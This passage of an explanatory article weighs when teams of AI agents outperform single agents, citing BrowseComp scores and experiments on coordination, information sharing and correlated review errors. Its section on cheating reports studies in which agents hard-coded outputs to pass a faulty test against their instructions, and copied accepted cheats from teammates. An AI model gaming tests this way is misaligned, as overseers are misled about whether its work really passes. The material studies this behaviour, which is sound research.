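| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

If each run covered all the questions, these gains are too large to be due to chance. The stronger model also gained more, whereas the 45% threshold would suggest it should gain less. But Kim and colleagues tried to equalise budgets, whereas a team in everyday use normally uses a larger budget than a single agent. A team of Opus 4.8 agents also did about as well as Mythos 5 alone, so using a team helped about as much as using the better model.

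Extra tokens could account for much of the gain. In Anthropic's 2025 analysis, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in BrowseComp performance. That figure describes differences between runs, so it does not mean that 80% of a team's advantage comes from tokens. The model also matters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent*, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

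A fair comparison for the team would be a single agent with the same number of tokens, which it could spend on a longer search or a second attempt. If a second attempt by Mythos 5 correctly answered 44% of the questions it had missed, and the agent could recognise which answers were right, its score would rise from 88.0% to 93.3%, the same as the team's. BrowseComp suits this approach because its answers are easy to check. The scores in the table don't show whether a second attempt would do that well.

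*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) compares a team with separate agents on a different search task, finding security flaws in software. The team's 45 agents worked on 15 projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to search. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

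The team seems to have found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but about half of the flaws it found were in code that those agents weren't told to search. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable on the same code. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would find more than using either alone. The team's main advantage was its freedom to search where it expected to find flaws.

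### Agents that share too little or think alike

Work in which agents depend on each other is harder. Anthropic also had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that nobody merged. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

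In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. In larger teams, both total tokens and tokens per agent increased. This result is about token use, so it does not mean that eight agents produce the best software.

Agents may also fail to pass on what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models 17% to 36% of the time.

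A team of web agents could make the same mistake. Suppose three agents find an old price for a product and a fourth finds a notice that the price has changed. The fourth agent has to report the notice, and the lead agent has to give it more weight than the three matching reports.

Having agents check each other's work helps less when the agents are alike. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both will miss only 4%. If they run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors, both could miss close to 20%. In one case at Anthropic, 18 out of 30 agents gave a branch of their code exactly the same name, which shows how similar they were. A reviewer that runs on a different model or has direct access to the evidence should be more useful.

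### Cheating that spreads through a team

Sharing work also lets bad methods spread. One is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail that test. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it broke the first rule to pass the faulty test, for instance by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

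Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still broke the rule. The record had shown them a method that worked, as well as indicating what was allowed. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came early: 20% of warned agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

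Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These rates don't apply to every team. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a flawed test, so the results don't show how often web agents would copy a cheat.

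Magentic-One clears its agents' memory after a change of plan, and one finding suggests this may limit the spread of cheating, provided any notes carried over don't pass on the bad method. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

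### Where a Magentic-One-style team still makes sense

An orchestrator with specialised workers is most useful for broad searches whose parts are largely independent, such as finding 30 surgeons and recording the same five details about each. The orchestrator can give each worker a few surgeons and the same written conditions, and one agent can then fill in the spreadsheet. This saves time only if the workers run in parallel.

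A separate worker can also help when a task involves a lot of material but needs only a small part of it. For example, a file agent might read a 400-page report and return one table with its page number. This keeps the rest of the report out of the orchestrator's context, and the orchestrator can use the page number to check the table against the original.

Specialised models are worth adding when the main model lacks an ability, as o3 did with finding things on the screen. The benefit shrinks once the main model can do the job itself, as newer models increasingly can. Tool-based teams are therefore harder to justify now than in 2024.

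A single agent is usually better for a chain of dependent steps, such as changing a setting on one website and then testing the result, and for editing a document whose parts must be consistent. If the work is important enough to justify the cost, a second agent can review it from a fresh context before anyone accepts it, while only the first agent makes changes.

Teams may become useful for more kinds of work as developers train models to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that trained teams would replace teams that rely mainly on elaborate instructions. Microsoft has moved in this direction by training MagenticBrain to delegate browser tasks and Fara1.5 to carry them out.
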